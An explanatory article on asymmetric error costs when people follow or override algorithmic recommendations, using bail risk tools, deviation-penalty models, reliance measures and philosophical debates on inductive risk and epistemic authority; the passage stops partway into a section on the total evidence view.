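# Asymmetric error costs in automated decisions: when ignoring a correct recommendation is worse than following a wrong one

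## What are the two errors, and what does each cost?

In many courts, banks, workplaces and schools, software recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. That person can err by ignoring a correct recommendation or by following a wrong one. The costs of error are asymmetric when one of these mistakes does more harm than the other. This difference affects how much weight the person should give the advice and how much they will give it in practice.

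At a bail hearing in the United States, for example, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until trial or must stay in jail, often unless they can pay bail. Suppose the judge has a printout recommending either "detain" or "release". Releasing someone against a "detain" recommendation risks a new crime or a missed court date, while following it may jail someone who would have caused no trouble. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant facing drug, gun and traffic charges who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Even a few days in jail can make a person lose their job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

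### Prediction, recommendation and decision

A prediction is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released. A recommendation is an action that someone has attached to the prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls it the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Someone has to choose the recommendation threshold, the predicted risk above which the system proposes the cautious action, because the prediction alone doesn't determine it. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for anyone who scored below 14 on a risk scale that went up to 24. Albright estimates that a threshold of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

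The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that dozens of US jurisdictions provide to judges, separates prediction from recommendation. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a flag for violent crime (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning scores into a recommendation, so two counties can give different advice about the same person.

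Most of this advice is less blunt than "detain." According to Advancing Pretrial's *guide to the release condition matrix*, the scores alone do not direct a judge to release or detain anyone. Under the best practices in its *PSA Requirements* (2022), the local framework should never include detention or financial conditions. Practice varies, and in Dane County, Wisconsin, the framework recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. Here, "detain" and "release" stand for the more and the less cautious choice, because having only two options makes the arithmetic easier.

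Albright describes a range of four arrangements. In the first, people decide with no algorithmic input. In the second, they see a prediction but no recommendation. In the third, they see both and still make the decision. In the fourth, a rule determines the outcome and no one has discretion. The choice between following and ignoring advice arises mainly in the third, but people can also treat a prediction alone as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of a doctor who takes a high risk score as a recommendation to test the patient.

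### The table of errors

c_I is the cost of needless caution, and c_II is the cost of a missed danger. The notation comes from McLaughlin and Spiess, who set the cost of a right decision to zero. The last column below uses invented costs of c_I = 1 and c_II = 4. "Harm" means a new crime or a missed court date.

| Recommendation | Decision | What the defendant would do on release | Result | Cost |
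|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Detain | Harm | Followed a correct recommendation | 0 |
| Detain | Detain | No harm | Followed a wrong recommendation | c_I = 1 |
| Detain | Release | Harm | Ignored a correct recommendation | c_II = 4 |
| Detain | Release | No harm | Ignored a wrong recommendation | 0 |
| Release | Release | No harm | Followed a correct recommendation | 0 |
| Release | Release | Harm | Followed a wrong recommendation | c_II = 4 |
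| Release | Detain | No harm | Ignored a correct recommendation | c_I = 1 |
| Release | Detain | Harm | Ignored a wrong recommendation | 0 |

Statisticians usually sort errors differently, by the decision and the outcome alone. A false positive is a cautious action towards someone who would have done no harm, and a false negative is a failure to take that action towards someone who does harm. For bail, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count unnecessary cash bail as a false positive and release followed by rearrest as a false negative. These terms leave out the recommendation, so a needless detention is a false positive whether the judge followed a "detain" recommendation or overrode a "release" one. An override is any decision against the recommendation, whatever the reason, and it is right in half of the override rows above.

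### When caution is worth its cost

Write p for the probability that the defendant would do harm on release. Releasing the defendant then has an expected cost of p × c_II, because the judge pays for a missed danger only if there was one. Detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Detention is the cheaper bet when

p × c_II > (1 − p) × c_I,

which rearranges to

p > c_I / (c_I + c_II).

With costs of 1 and 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. To check this, take 100 defendants who each pose a 20% risk. Releasing them all leads to 20 harms at a cost of 4 each, or 80, and detaining them all leads to 80 needless detentions at a cost of 1 each, which is also 80. At a 30% risk, release would cost 120 and detention 70, while at 10% release would cost 40 and detention 90.

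The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, it is 0.5. If needless caution were four times as bad as a missed danger, it would rise to 0.8, an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the first formal medical versions of this rule to papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980, and find the same structure in bail, credit scoring and fraud detection. One of their examples is an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. If that number had come from the formula, it would imply that a missed cancer is about 59 times as bad as a needless course of drugs.

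The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that among all the people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% go on to do the thing predicted. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) contains a proof that someone with only a calibrated score to go on does best to treat it as the true probability and apply the threshold above. With calibrated scores, only the threshold has to change when the costs do. However, a tool can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling defendants apart, as it would be if it assigned all of them the average risk.

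Many tools do not give a probability. Kentucky judges heard only "low", "moderate" or "high", and Albright notes that such levels rank defendants without revealing anyone's absolute risk. A judge therefore cannot compare "moderate" with a threshold such as 0.2. Dominitz and Manski show that when a tool does give probabilities but its model is wrong, the threshold that would be ideal for accurate predictions may no longer be the best.

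The costs are harder to estimate than the formula is to state. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. By those values, jailing someone for a month would break even only if it were certain to prevent an aggravated assault. But defendants in the highest-risk group of one widely used tool had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence on average. The survey leaves out public spending and fear in the community, which Stevenson and Mayson expect on both sides of the comparison.

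Their comparison also reveals a simplification in the table, which counts the harm of a justified detention as zero even though jail harms dangerous people too. To account for that harm, c_II must be the harm of the crime minus the harm of the detention that would have prevented it. If the harm of a detention is 1 and c_II is 4, the harm of the crime must be 5. By the survey's median values, a month's detention is as harmful as an assault, so c_II would be zero and the threshold for detention would be certainty. The values 1 and 4 therefore help illustrate the logic, but they are not estimates of the actual harm from bail errors.

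### The asymmetry depends on the advice

The cost ratio is the cost of ignoring a correct recommendation divided by the cost of following a wrong one. For a "detain" recommendation, ignoring a correct one means releasing someone dangerous, at a cost of 4, and following a wrong one means jailing someone harmless, at a cost of 1, so the ratio is 4. For a "release" recommendation, ignoring a correct one means jailing someone harmless and following a wrong one means releasing someone dangerous, so the ratio is 1/4.

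A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will lose more by ignoring a correct "refuse" than by following a wrong one, but the reverse is true for "approve". Whatever the two costs are, the ratio between the cost of ignoring a correct recommendation and the cost of following a wrong one is the reciprocal of the ratio for the opposite recommendation. So if only outcomes count, ignoring correct advice cannot be worse than following wrong advice for both recommendations.

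For ignoring a correct recommendation to be worse than following a wrong one, whether the tool recommends jail or release, some cost must depend on the advice as well as the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess add such a cost to their model, a deviation penalty for errors that go against the recommendation. Suppose wrongly jailing someone costs the judge 1 and wrongly releasing someone costs 4. When the tool recommends release, the penalty would have to exceed 3 before wrongly jailing someone against its advice cost more than wrongly releasing someone on its advice.

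### Correct in hindsight and best in advance

A recommendation is correct if the action it proposes would have had the better outcome. Such a recommendation is often not the one that was best given the information available at the time. Suppose detaining a harmless defendant has a cost of 1 and releasing a dangerous one has a cost of 4. At a 30% risk of harm, "detain" is the better choice, yet seven in ten of these recommendations are wrong in hindsight because the defendant would have done no harm. At a 10% risk, "release" is the better choice, and one time in ten the defendant does harm. A high rate of "detain" recommendations that turn out wrong therefore does not prove that the tool or its threshold is faulty. A sensible threshold produces such a rate when missed dangers cost much more than needless caution. Dominitz and Manski accordingly assess a decision against the choice that would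 have been best in advance for someone who knew the true probability.

The best decision also depends on whose information is used. In McLaughlin and Spiess's bail example, the judge learns something from the defendant's answers in court that the software lacks, while the software uses a large database of past defendants. Overriding the tool may therefore be the best decision given everything known about the case, even though the tool's recommendation was the best one given its own data.

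Hindsight is often unavailable in any case. Once a judge has jailed a defendant, nobody can observe what that person would have done on release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Ben-Michael and colleagues had to design their evaluation around it. They also acknowledge that a decision's correctness may depend on what would happen under both options, which is the problem that Imai and colleagues take up. They divide defendants into four groups:

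- "safe" defendants, who would avoid rearrest with or without cash bail
- "preventable" cases, in which bail would avert a rearrest
- "hopeless" cases, in which rearrest would follow either way
- "backlash" cases, in which bail would itself lead to a rearrest that release would have avoided

Cash bail improves the outcome only in the preventable cases. The PSA predicts behaviour on release, so a high score doesn't show whether a case is preventable or hopeless. The table above doesn't separate the two either, because it assumes that caution works. In a Utah trial that Imai and colleagues ran, judges saw the PSA for a randomly chosen set of defendants and decided the other cases without it. In those other cases, judges imposed cash bail on some defendants for whom the PSA would not have recommended unconditional release either. Of these defendants, 23.1% had a new arrest or citation within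 two years. The raw figures don't show how many of the rest would have had one without bail.

### Who bears the cost

The costs described so far have not been assigned to anyone. The social cost of an error is what it costs everyone affected, including the defendant, their family, any victim and the public. The private cost is what it costs the person who made the decision. In the Kentucky case, the 83 days in jail were part of the social cost but not of the judge's private cost. Albright's model of bail assumes the extreme case, in which judges care only about damage to their reputations.

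A gap between private and social costs moves the threshold for detention even if the judge predicts risk perfectly. Suppose the social cost is still 1 for a needless detention and 4 for a missed danger, but the judge feels only a quarter of the first and all of the second. The judge's threshold is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 6%, while the social threshold is 20%. The judge jails every defendant whose risk lies between those figures, although releasing them would do less harm overall.

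## When does a difference in cost make a recommendation effectively binding?

A judge who weighs needless detentions and missed dangers exactly as society does may still follow a recommendation too often if an error has worse consequences for the judge when it goes against the recommendation. How large this effect can be depends partly on how likely the recommendation is to be correct.

Write q for that probability, K_I for the cost of ignoring a correct recommendation and K_F for the cost of following a wrong one. Following has an expected cost of (1 − q) × K_F and ignoring has one of q × K_I, so following is at least as cheap when

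q ≥ K_F / (K_F + K_I).

The right-hand side is the deference threshold, which has the same form as the risk threshold for detention but applies to any recommendation. For "detain", with K_F = 1 and K_I = 4, the threshold is 0.2. For "release", the two costs swap and the threshold is 0.8, so the same judge should require much more certainty to follow "release" than to follow "detain".

Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants a tool recommends detaining would do harm if released, so its "detain" recommendations are correct 30% of the time. Since 30% is above the 20% threshold, a judge who knows nothing else should follow the recommendation. But judges usually learn something else at the hearing, and the recommendation is effectively binding only if that evidence is almost never strong enough to change the decision.

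### The evidence an override needs

This is easiest to calculate in odds. The odds that a recommendation is correct are its probability of being correct divided by its probability of being wrong, here 30/70, or about 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio. For example, *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains that the odds that a patient has a disease after a test are the odds before the test times the likelihood ratio of the result.

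For evidence against a recommendation, let L be the probability of seeing that evidence if the recommendation is wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if the recommendation is correct. The odds of correctness then fall from q/(1 − q) to that number divided by L. An override is the cheaper bet once the new odds are below K_F/K_I, which means that

L > q/(1 − q) × K_I/K_F.

The counter-evidence has to be stronger than the odds that the recommendation is correct, multiplied by the cost ratio. In the example, that is 0.43 × 4, or about 1.7.

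Suppose some defendants bring a letter from an employer who is keeping their job open. Of the harmless defendants, 60% have one, but only 20% of the dangerous ones do, so L is 3. Among the 100 defendants, 42 harmless and 6 dangerous people have a letter. "Detain" is correct for only 12.5% of these 48, which is below the 20% threshold. Detaining them all would cost 42 and releasing them all would cost 6 × 4 = 24, so the letter should change the decision.

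Adding a deviation penalty of 6 raises the judge's K_I from 4 to 10. The judge incurs this penalty, which might represent hostile press coverage or a lost election, whenever someone released against a "detain" recommendation does harm. The deference threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and the counter-evidence needed rises to 0.43 × 10, or about 4.3, so the letter is no longer enough. The judge detains the 48 defendants because releasing them would cost the judge 60, while detaining them costs 42. The defendants are no more dangerous than before, but detaining them costs society 42, when releasing them would have cost it 24.

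The judge wrongly disregards any evidence with a likelihood ratio between 1.7 and 4.3, and evidence in that range can be fairly good. The example medical test in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 for a negative result, so healthy people get that result about 3.3 times as often as sick people. Counter-evidence that strong would justify an override under the social costs, but a judge who faces the penalty would still follow the recommendation.

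Signal detection theory, which studies how people and instruments tell signals from noise, contains the same rule. Following Robinson and Sorkin (1985), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies it to a person with an alarm system. After an alarm, the person should act on weaker signs of danger than usual, and the odds and costs determine how much weaker. With a 30% chance of danger after an alarm and costs of 1 and 4, the paper's formula gives a cutoff of 70/30 × 1/4, or about 0.58. This is the reciprocal of the 1.7 calculated above, because the formula measures evidence for danger instead of evidence against it.

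### McLaughlin and Spiess's model

McLaughlin and Spiess put the deviation penalty into a principal–agent model, the economist's usual way of describing someone who relies on another person to act. The principal designs the algorithm and the agent, here a judge, makes the decision. The model has four steps:

1. The principal chooses a rule that turns the algorithm's information into "detain" or "release".
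2. A case arrives. The judge and the algorithm share some facts about it, such as the defendant's record. Each also receives a private signal, H for the judge and M for the algorithm.
3. The judge sees the shared facts, H and the recommendation, but not M, and decides.
4. The defendant does harm or does not, and the principal and the judge bear their costs.

The principal pays c_I for a needless detention and c_II for a missed danger. The judge pays the same amounts plus two possible penalties. The first, Δ_II, applies when the judge releases someone against a "detain" recommendation and that person does harm. The other, Δ_I, applies when the judge detains someone against a "release" recommendation and that person would have done no harm. After "detain", the judge releases the defendant only if the risk, given everything the judge knows, is at most

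c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

After "release", the limit is

(c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I).

With costs of 1 and 4 and a Δ_II of 6, the limit after "detain" is 1/11, as in the letter example. The recommendation therefore improves decisions by giving the judge information about the risk, but makes them worse by moving the threshold the judge applies to that risk.

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an artificial case. H and M are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a defendant does harm exactly when H + M is at least 1. A judge who sees only H should put the risk at H. For instance, if H is 0.3, the defendant does harm only if M is at least 0.7, which has a probability of 30%. With costs of 1 and 4, a judge without a recommendation releases defendants whose H is at most 0.2.

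The algorithm recommends "detain" when M is above 0.5. For any H up to 0.5, that recommendation raises the risk from H to 2H, because it restricts M to the upper half of its range. A judge without a deviation penalty releases a defendant when 2H is at most 0.2, and so releases 10% of those with a "detain" recommendation. With a penalty of 6, the judge releases only when 2H is at most 1/11, and the share falls to 4.5%. The costs are the same as in the letter example, but the accuracy differs, because "detain" is correct 75% of the time here.

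McLaughlin and Spiess leave the costs as symbols. With costs of 1 and 4, the average social cost per defendant works out as follows:

| Arrangement | Highest H released after "detain" | Highest H released after "release" | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Recommendation, no penalty | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 6 for errors against "detain" | 0.045 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
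| Penalty of 20 for errors against either recommendation | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

In the first row the judge sees no recommendation, so the limit is the same for everyone. Adding a recommendation without a penalty halves the social cost. The penalty of 6 cuts releases after "detain" by more than half but raises the social cost by less than 4%, because the defendants it affects are close calls, with risks between 9% and 20%. In the letter example, the same penalty raises the cost per 100 defendants from 52 to 70. The harm from a penalty depends on how many cases fall between the two thresholds and how far those cases are from the social threshold.

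### Adherence and harm

Proposition 1 in McLaughlin and Spiess's paper is that, for a fixed recommendation rule, a higher penalty for wrongly overriding a recommendation never makes the judge less likely to follow it. The penalty changes the judge's decision threshold but not the judge's estimate of the risk, so raising it can turn an override into adherence but not the reverse. As the penalties grow without limit, the probability of a wrong override falls to zero, and the judge overrides only when certain that the recommended action is wrong. Even proof that a "detain" recommendation rested on another person's criminal record would not be enough for the judge to override it, because the defendant might still be dangerous.

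The first part of Proposition 2 is that a higher penalty never lowers the social cost, because whenever it makes the judge follow a recommendation instead of overriding it, overriding would have had a lower social cost. The second part is that in some settings every possible recommendation rule leads to worse decisions than having no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess argue for this with an extreme case where the penalties are very high and the algorithm knows much less than the judge, so the judge gives up a good private assessment to follow a poor recommendation. This proves that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. In the example with random numbers, if the algorithm keeps its cutoff of 0.5, the penalties for wrongly overriding each of the two recommendations must both reach about 11 before the judge would do better without the algorithm.

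Both parts of Proposition 2 assume that the judge and the principal agree about c_I and c_II. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if they disagree, a penalty may improve decisions. For example, a judge who feels only a quarter of the cost of a needless detention would detain anyone with a risk above 6%. A penalty of 0.75 for wrongly detaining someone against a "release" recommendation would raise the judge's threshold to (0.25 + 0.75) / (0.25 + 4 + 0.75), the social threshold of 20%. But this helps only when the tool recommends release. A penalty for wrongly releasing someone against a "detain" recommendation would lower the same judge's threshold even further.

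The model also assumes that the judge knows how reliable the recommendations are. Suppose a judge believes that "detain" is correct 60% of the time when the true figure is 30%. Even without fearing a penalty, this judge would require counter-evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 4 = 6. Someone who saw only the decisions might easily mistake the judge's excessive trust in the recommendations for fear of blame.

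### Bindingness is a matter of degree

How often a person can justify an override depends on the costs, the tool's accuracy and the evidence the person is likely to have. The table gives the likelihood ratio that counter-evidence must exceed to justify overriding a "detain" recommendation at different levels of tool accuracy.

| Probability that "detain" is correct | Without a penalty (K_I = 4) | With a penalty of 6 (K_I = 10) |
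|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 75% | 12 | 30 |
| 98% | 196 | 490 |

A value below 1 means that the judge should override by default and follow only if other evidence points towards danger. At 10% accuracy, the penalty reverses the default. At 98%, the recommendation is effectively binding with or without the penalty, because a judge at a short hearing will rarely learn anything that is 196 times as likely to be true of a harmless defendant as of a dangerous one. Following such a recommendation nearly every time is also the right policy, so a binding recommendation is not a problem in itself. Over-adherence occurs when the judge's evidence is strong enough to meet the value in the table's middle column but not the one in the last column.

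The same recommendation can bind one judge and not another, depending on what other evidence they have. If employers' letters are the only evidence, a judge at 30% accuracy can justify an override for 48 of the 100 defendants without the penalty and for none with it. If another court also interviews defendants, and some interviews produce counter-evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, its judges will override in those cases despite the penalty.

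High stakes do not make a recommendation binding if it is wrong often enough. Doctors may override more than 90% of the medication alerts that hospital software shows them, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Suppose an alert is correct 1% of the time and ignoring a correct one is 50 times as bad as following a wrong one. The 1% chance that the alert is correct is below the deference threshold of 1/51, or about 2%, so a doctor with no other information should still override it. The same article warns that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors miss the true alerts as well. The formula does not capture this because it assumes that people weigh each case.

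Some workplaces penalise people for following advice instead. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who loses standing when others see them rely on AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the loss of standing matters as much to the worker as ten percentage points of accuracy, the worker will ignore the AI when their own confidence is between 70% and 80%, even though following it would be more accurate. An organisation can therefore produce too much adherence or too little, depending on which choice it penalises.

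### The time and effort of an override

An override may also take work, such as writing down reasons or getting a supervisor's approval. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a fixed cost d for every override, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. After "detain", the judge's threshold becomes

(c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II),

or zero if d is larger than c_I. With a d of 0.5, the threshold falls from 20% to 10% and the counter-evidence needed rises to about 3.9. Half a unit of paperwork thus has almost the same effect as a penalty of 6, because the judge has to do the paperwork every time but pays the penalty only when the defendant does harm.

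When d is 1, the threshold reaches zero and the judge detains even someone who is certainly harmless, because an override has the same cost to the judge as a needless detention. A penalty that applies only to errors can't have this effect. For the judge who feels only a quarter of the cost of a needless detention, the threshold reaches zero when d is 0.25.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes one hospital's system for checking prescriptions, which had three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions with a mandatory-level alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. These figures are consistent with people following advice more when it is harder to override. But the levels also covered different kinds of problem, so doctors may have had better reasons to ignore the reminders.

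Forming an independent opinion takes effort too. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own at an effort cost of λ. The person gains γ for a correct final answer and loses β for a wrong one. If P_AI and P_H are the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, the person does best to accept when

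P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2, someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept an answer that is 70% likely to be right. The saved effort makes up for the lost accuracy, at least for the person who would otherwise do the work. That person will tolerate a smaller gap in accuracy as their stakes rise.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether payments could change this behaviour. They asked 180 people to identify objects in distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned a fixed amount per correct answer. A second earned less per answer but received a bonus for each one they got right without the AI, and a third could earn a larger bonus only on photographs where the AI had low confidence. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved performance, while the bonus on every photograph led people to sacrifice accuracy to earn it. People's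 reliance on the AI therefore depended partly on what they stood to gain, although a judge's incentives are very different from a few pence for naming objects.

A deviation penalty also removes the judge's reason to gather evidence. Suppose the judge has to phone employers to find out which defendants would have a letter. Using this evidence lowers the social cost per 100 defendants from 70 to 52, so a judge who weighs errors as society does would accept up to 0.18 units of effort per call. With the penalty of 6, no letter can change the decision, so calling is pointless. The court's files would then not show that the judge had disregarded any evidence, because none was collected.

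Even without a penalty for deviating from advice, the effort of gathering more information can make advice harmful, but only in more complicated decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a person who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts. If the world can be in only two states, such as a treatment being harmful or not, advice never makes the final decisions worse on average, for a broad class of information costs, but it can when there are three states. In the paper's example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop testing, even though the tests would have led to better treatment.

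Proposition 2 differs because a deviation penalty can make a recommendation harmful even with only two states. Real bail decisions may well have more than two. Dividing defendants into safe, preventable, hopeless and backlash cases gives four, so the reassuring result of Chen and colleagues would not apply.

### Why a high follow rate is weak evidence

If judges' decisions match 90% of a tool's recommendations, the recommendations might be binding, or the judges might have made the same decisions without them. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) separate these possibilities by asking what a person would do with each possible recommendation and with none. Someone who "complies" does whatever the tool recommends. Someone who "ignores" it makes the same decision regardless, but appears to follow the tool whenever its recommendation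 matches that decision.

In a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues had a PSA recommendation for every case, but judges saw it only in a random selection of cases. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where they saw it and 69.9% of those where they did not. When the recommendation was release on a signature, judges who saw it followed it 89% of the time, but most of that agreement cannot be attributed to deference, because judges made the same decision 85% of the time without seeing it. When the recommendation was cash bail, decisions matched it 52% of the time when judges saw it and 43% when they did not.

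By a rough estimate from the cash bail figures, showing judges the recommendation changed one in seven of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. Without it, they would have chosen a signature bond in about 57 of every 100 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and seeing it changed about 8 of those decisions. This assumes that no judge chose a signature bond just to defy the recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of recommendations that a person follows among those that conflict with their own initial choice. By that measure, the cash bail recommendation was far from binding.

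Guo and colleagues then compare this share with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They object to the common practice of counting every wrong recommendation that someone follows as over-reliance. For a judge whose only evidence is a "detain" recommendation that is correct 30% of the time, the best policy is to follow it, but doing so would be counted as over-reliance in 70% of cases. They also distinguish following too often from following in the wrong cases. A judge who released 48 of the 100 defendants at random would follow the recommendation as often as one who released the 48 with letters, but the social cost would be 94 instead of 52.

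Douer and Meyer measure a person's own share in a decision as the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the tool's output is known, divided by the uncertainty before. The measure is 0 if the output determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated. Applied to the Dane County counts, it is about 0.83 for judges who saw the recommendation and 0.91 for judges who did not. The second value is below 1 even though the recommendation could not have influenced those judges, so a low value can also reflect decisions that simply agree with the recommendation.

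In Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments, the measure was generally close to what their model of a perfectly rational person predicted. The exception was people who were bad at the task and used a much better system. They relied on the system less than they should have, so a recommendation that should have been almost binding was not.

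## Can it be rational to follow a recommendation you think is probably wrong?

Following a recommendation that is probably wrong can be rational if the action does little harm compared with the danger it guards against. In the running example, "detain" recommendations are correct only 30% of the time, yet a judge who knows nothing else should follow them, because wrongly detaining someone has a cost of 1 and wrongly releasing someone has a cost of 4. The judge detains the defendant while believing that they would probably do no harm. That belief matches the evidence, and detention is still rational because an action should also reflect the cost of each possible mistake.

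People follow fire alarms that they think are probably false. Suppose an office alarm is right one time in fifty, and each worker loses 1 unit of utility by leaving the building and 1,000 by staying during a real fire. The workers should leave whenever the chance of fire is above about 0.1%. When the alarm sounds, the chance is 2%, so they should leave even though they think there is probably no fire.

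Few people would accept the same reasoning for imprisoning someone for several years because of a 2% chance that they are dangerous. One difference is that a mistaken prison term does far more harm than a false fire alarm. Another is that the workers who lose ten minutes to a false alarm are the people a real alarm would save, whereas a prisoner bears most of the harm of a measure that protects others. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) similarly argues that minimising a predictive model's average loss serves the decision-maker and the population but is harder to justify to the individual.

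Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds the fire-alarm pattern in Plato's *Meno*. When Meno doubts that inquiry can lead to knowledge, Socrates answers in part that people will be better off for trying. Jeffrey reads this as an argument from expected value. With the numbers he chooses "for amusement", inquiry is worthwhile even if its chance of success is one in a thousand. Socrates must commit himself to inquiry but need not believe that he will succeed.

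### How much evidence is enough?

The consequences of error may also affect what an expert should accept as true. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that value judgements are part of science itself because scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must judge whether it is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a scientist should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

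Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists run the same risk earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Each dose group had 50 female rats, too few to detect one extra case of cancer per hundred rats. The lowest dose produced no clear increase in cancer, which could mean either that the dose was safe or that the study was too small to show the harm. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

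Jeffrey agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but he concludes that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the batch, the verdict will be wrong for one of them, and always applying the strictest standard would reject a batch the vet could use. Jeffrey would have the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh it against the consequences of a mistake.

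Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, but admits that the difficulties with his view may be fatal. Douglas adds that outsiders never see many of a scientist's earlier choices, so they cannot weigh the risks. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

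### Does a recommending system report or decide?

A tool that outputs "30%" does roughly what Jeffrey wanted, but one that outputs only "detain" has a judgement about how bad each error is built into it, as Rudner's argument suggests. If the tool recommends detention whenever the risk is above 20%, a judge who sees "detain" learns only that the risk is above 20%. A judge who considers the two errors equally bad needs to know whether it is above 50%. Similarly, a vet who hears only that a vaccine isn't safe enough for children can't tell whether it is safe enough for animals.

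Risk levels such as "moderate" fall in between. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), developers of criminal justice tools usually have no legal or theoretical basis for how they convert probabilities into levels. Judges may interpret the same probability differently, so levels can make them more consistent, but levels also discard information.

Even a score that looks like a probability can reflect someone's view of how costly each type of error is. Karaca (2021) describes in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* how developers assign a cost to each type of error and then train a model to minimise the total cost. For a bank's credit model, those costs depend on how the bank balances taking financial risks against financial security.

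A user who doesn't know about these costs may count them twice. Suppose developers give missed dangers four times the weight of false alarms in training. With common training methods, the odds implied by the model's score will be about four times the true odds. A defendant with a true risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, gets a score of 50%. A judge who mistakes the scores for probabilities and detains everyone who scores above 20% will detain everyone whose true risk is above about 6%.

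Karaca partly accepts Jeffrey's division of labour. Measuring how well a model's predictions match test data requires no judgement about social costs, but deciding whether the match is good enough for a particular use does.

*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) would require stronger evidence from an algorithm that makes life-or-death treatment decisions alone than from one that assists medical staff. But if the staff almost never override the algorithm, its errors have nearly the same consequences as if it decided alone, so it should meet the stricter standard.

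### Should a recommendation replace your own reasons?

Before weighing the consequences of each error, a person has to estimate how likely the recommendation is to be correct. Philosophers disagree about how to make this estimate when the source is more reliable than the person. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) holds the preemption view, on which an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" rather than being added to them. She applies this view mainly to people and institutions, but she also allows an object to be an authority, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*.

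The argument for replacement runs roughly as follows:

1. The authority is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. It has already considered the relevant evidence that I have.
3. If I let my own reasons count, I will sometimes reject its answer, and I will usually be wrong when I do.
4. I am therefore more likely to reach the truth if its answer replaces my reasons.

Suppose a tool answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 65% correctly, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 41 of every 100 questions, and the tool will be right on 28 of those. A person who overrides the tool in a random selection of these disagreements can expect to be less accurate than if they always followed it.

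The total evidence view has different premises:

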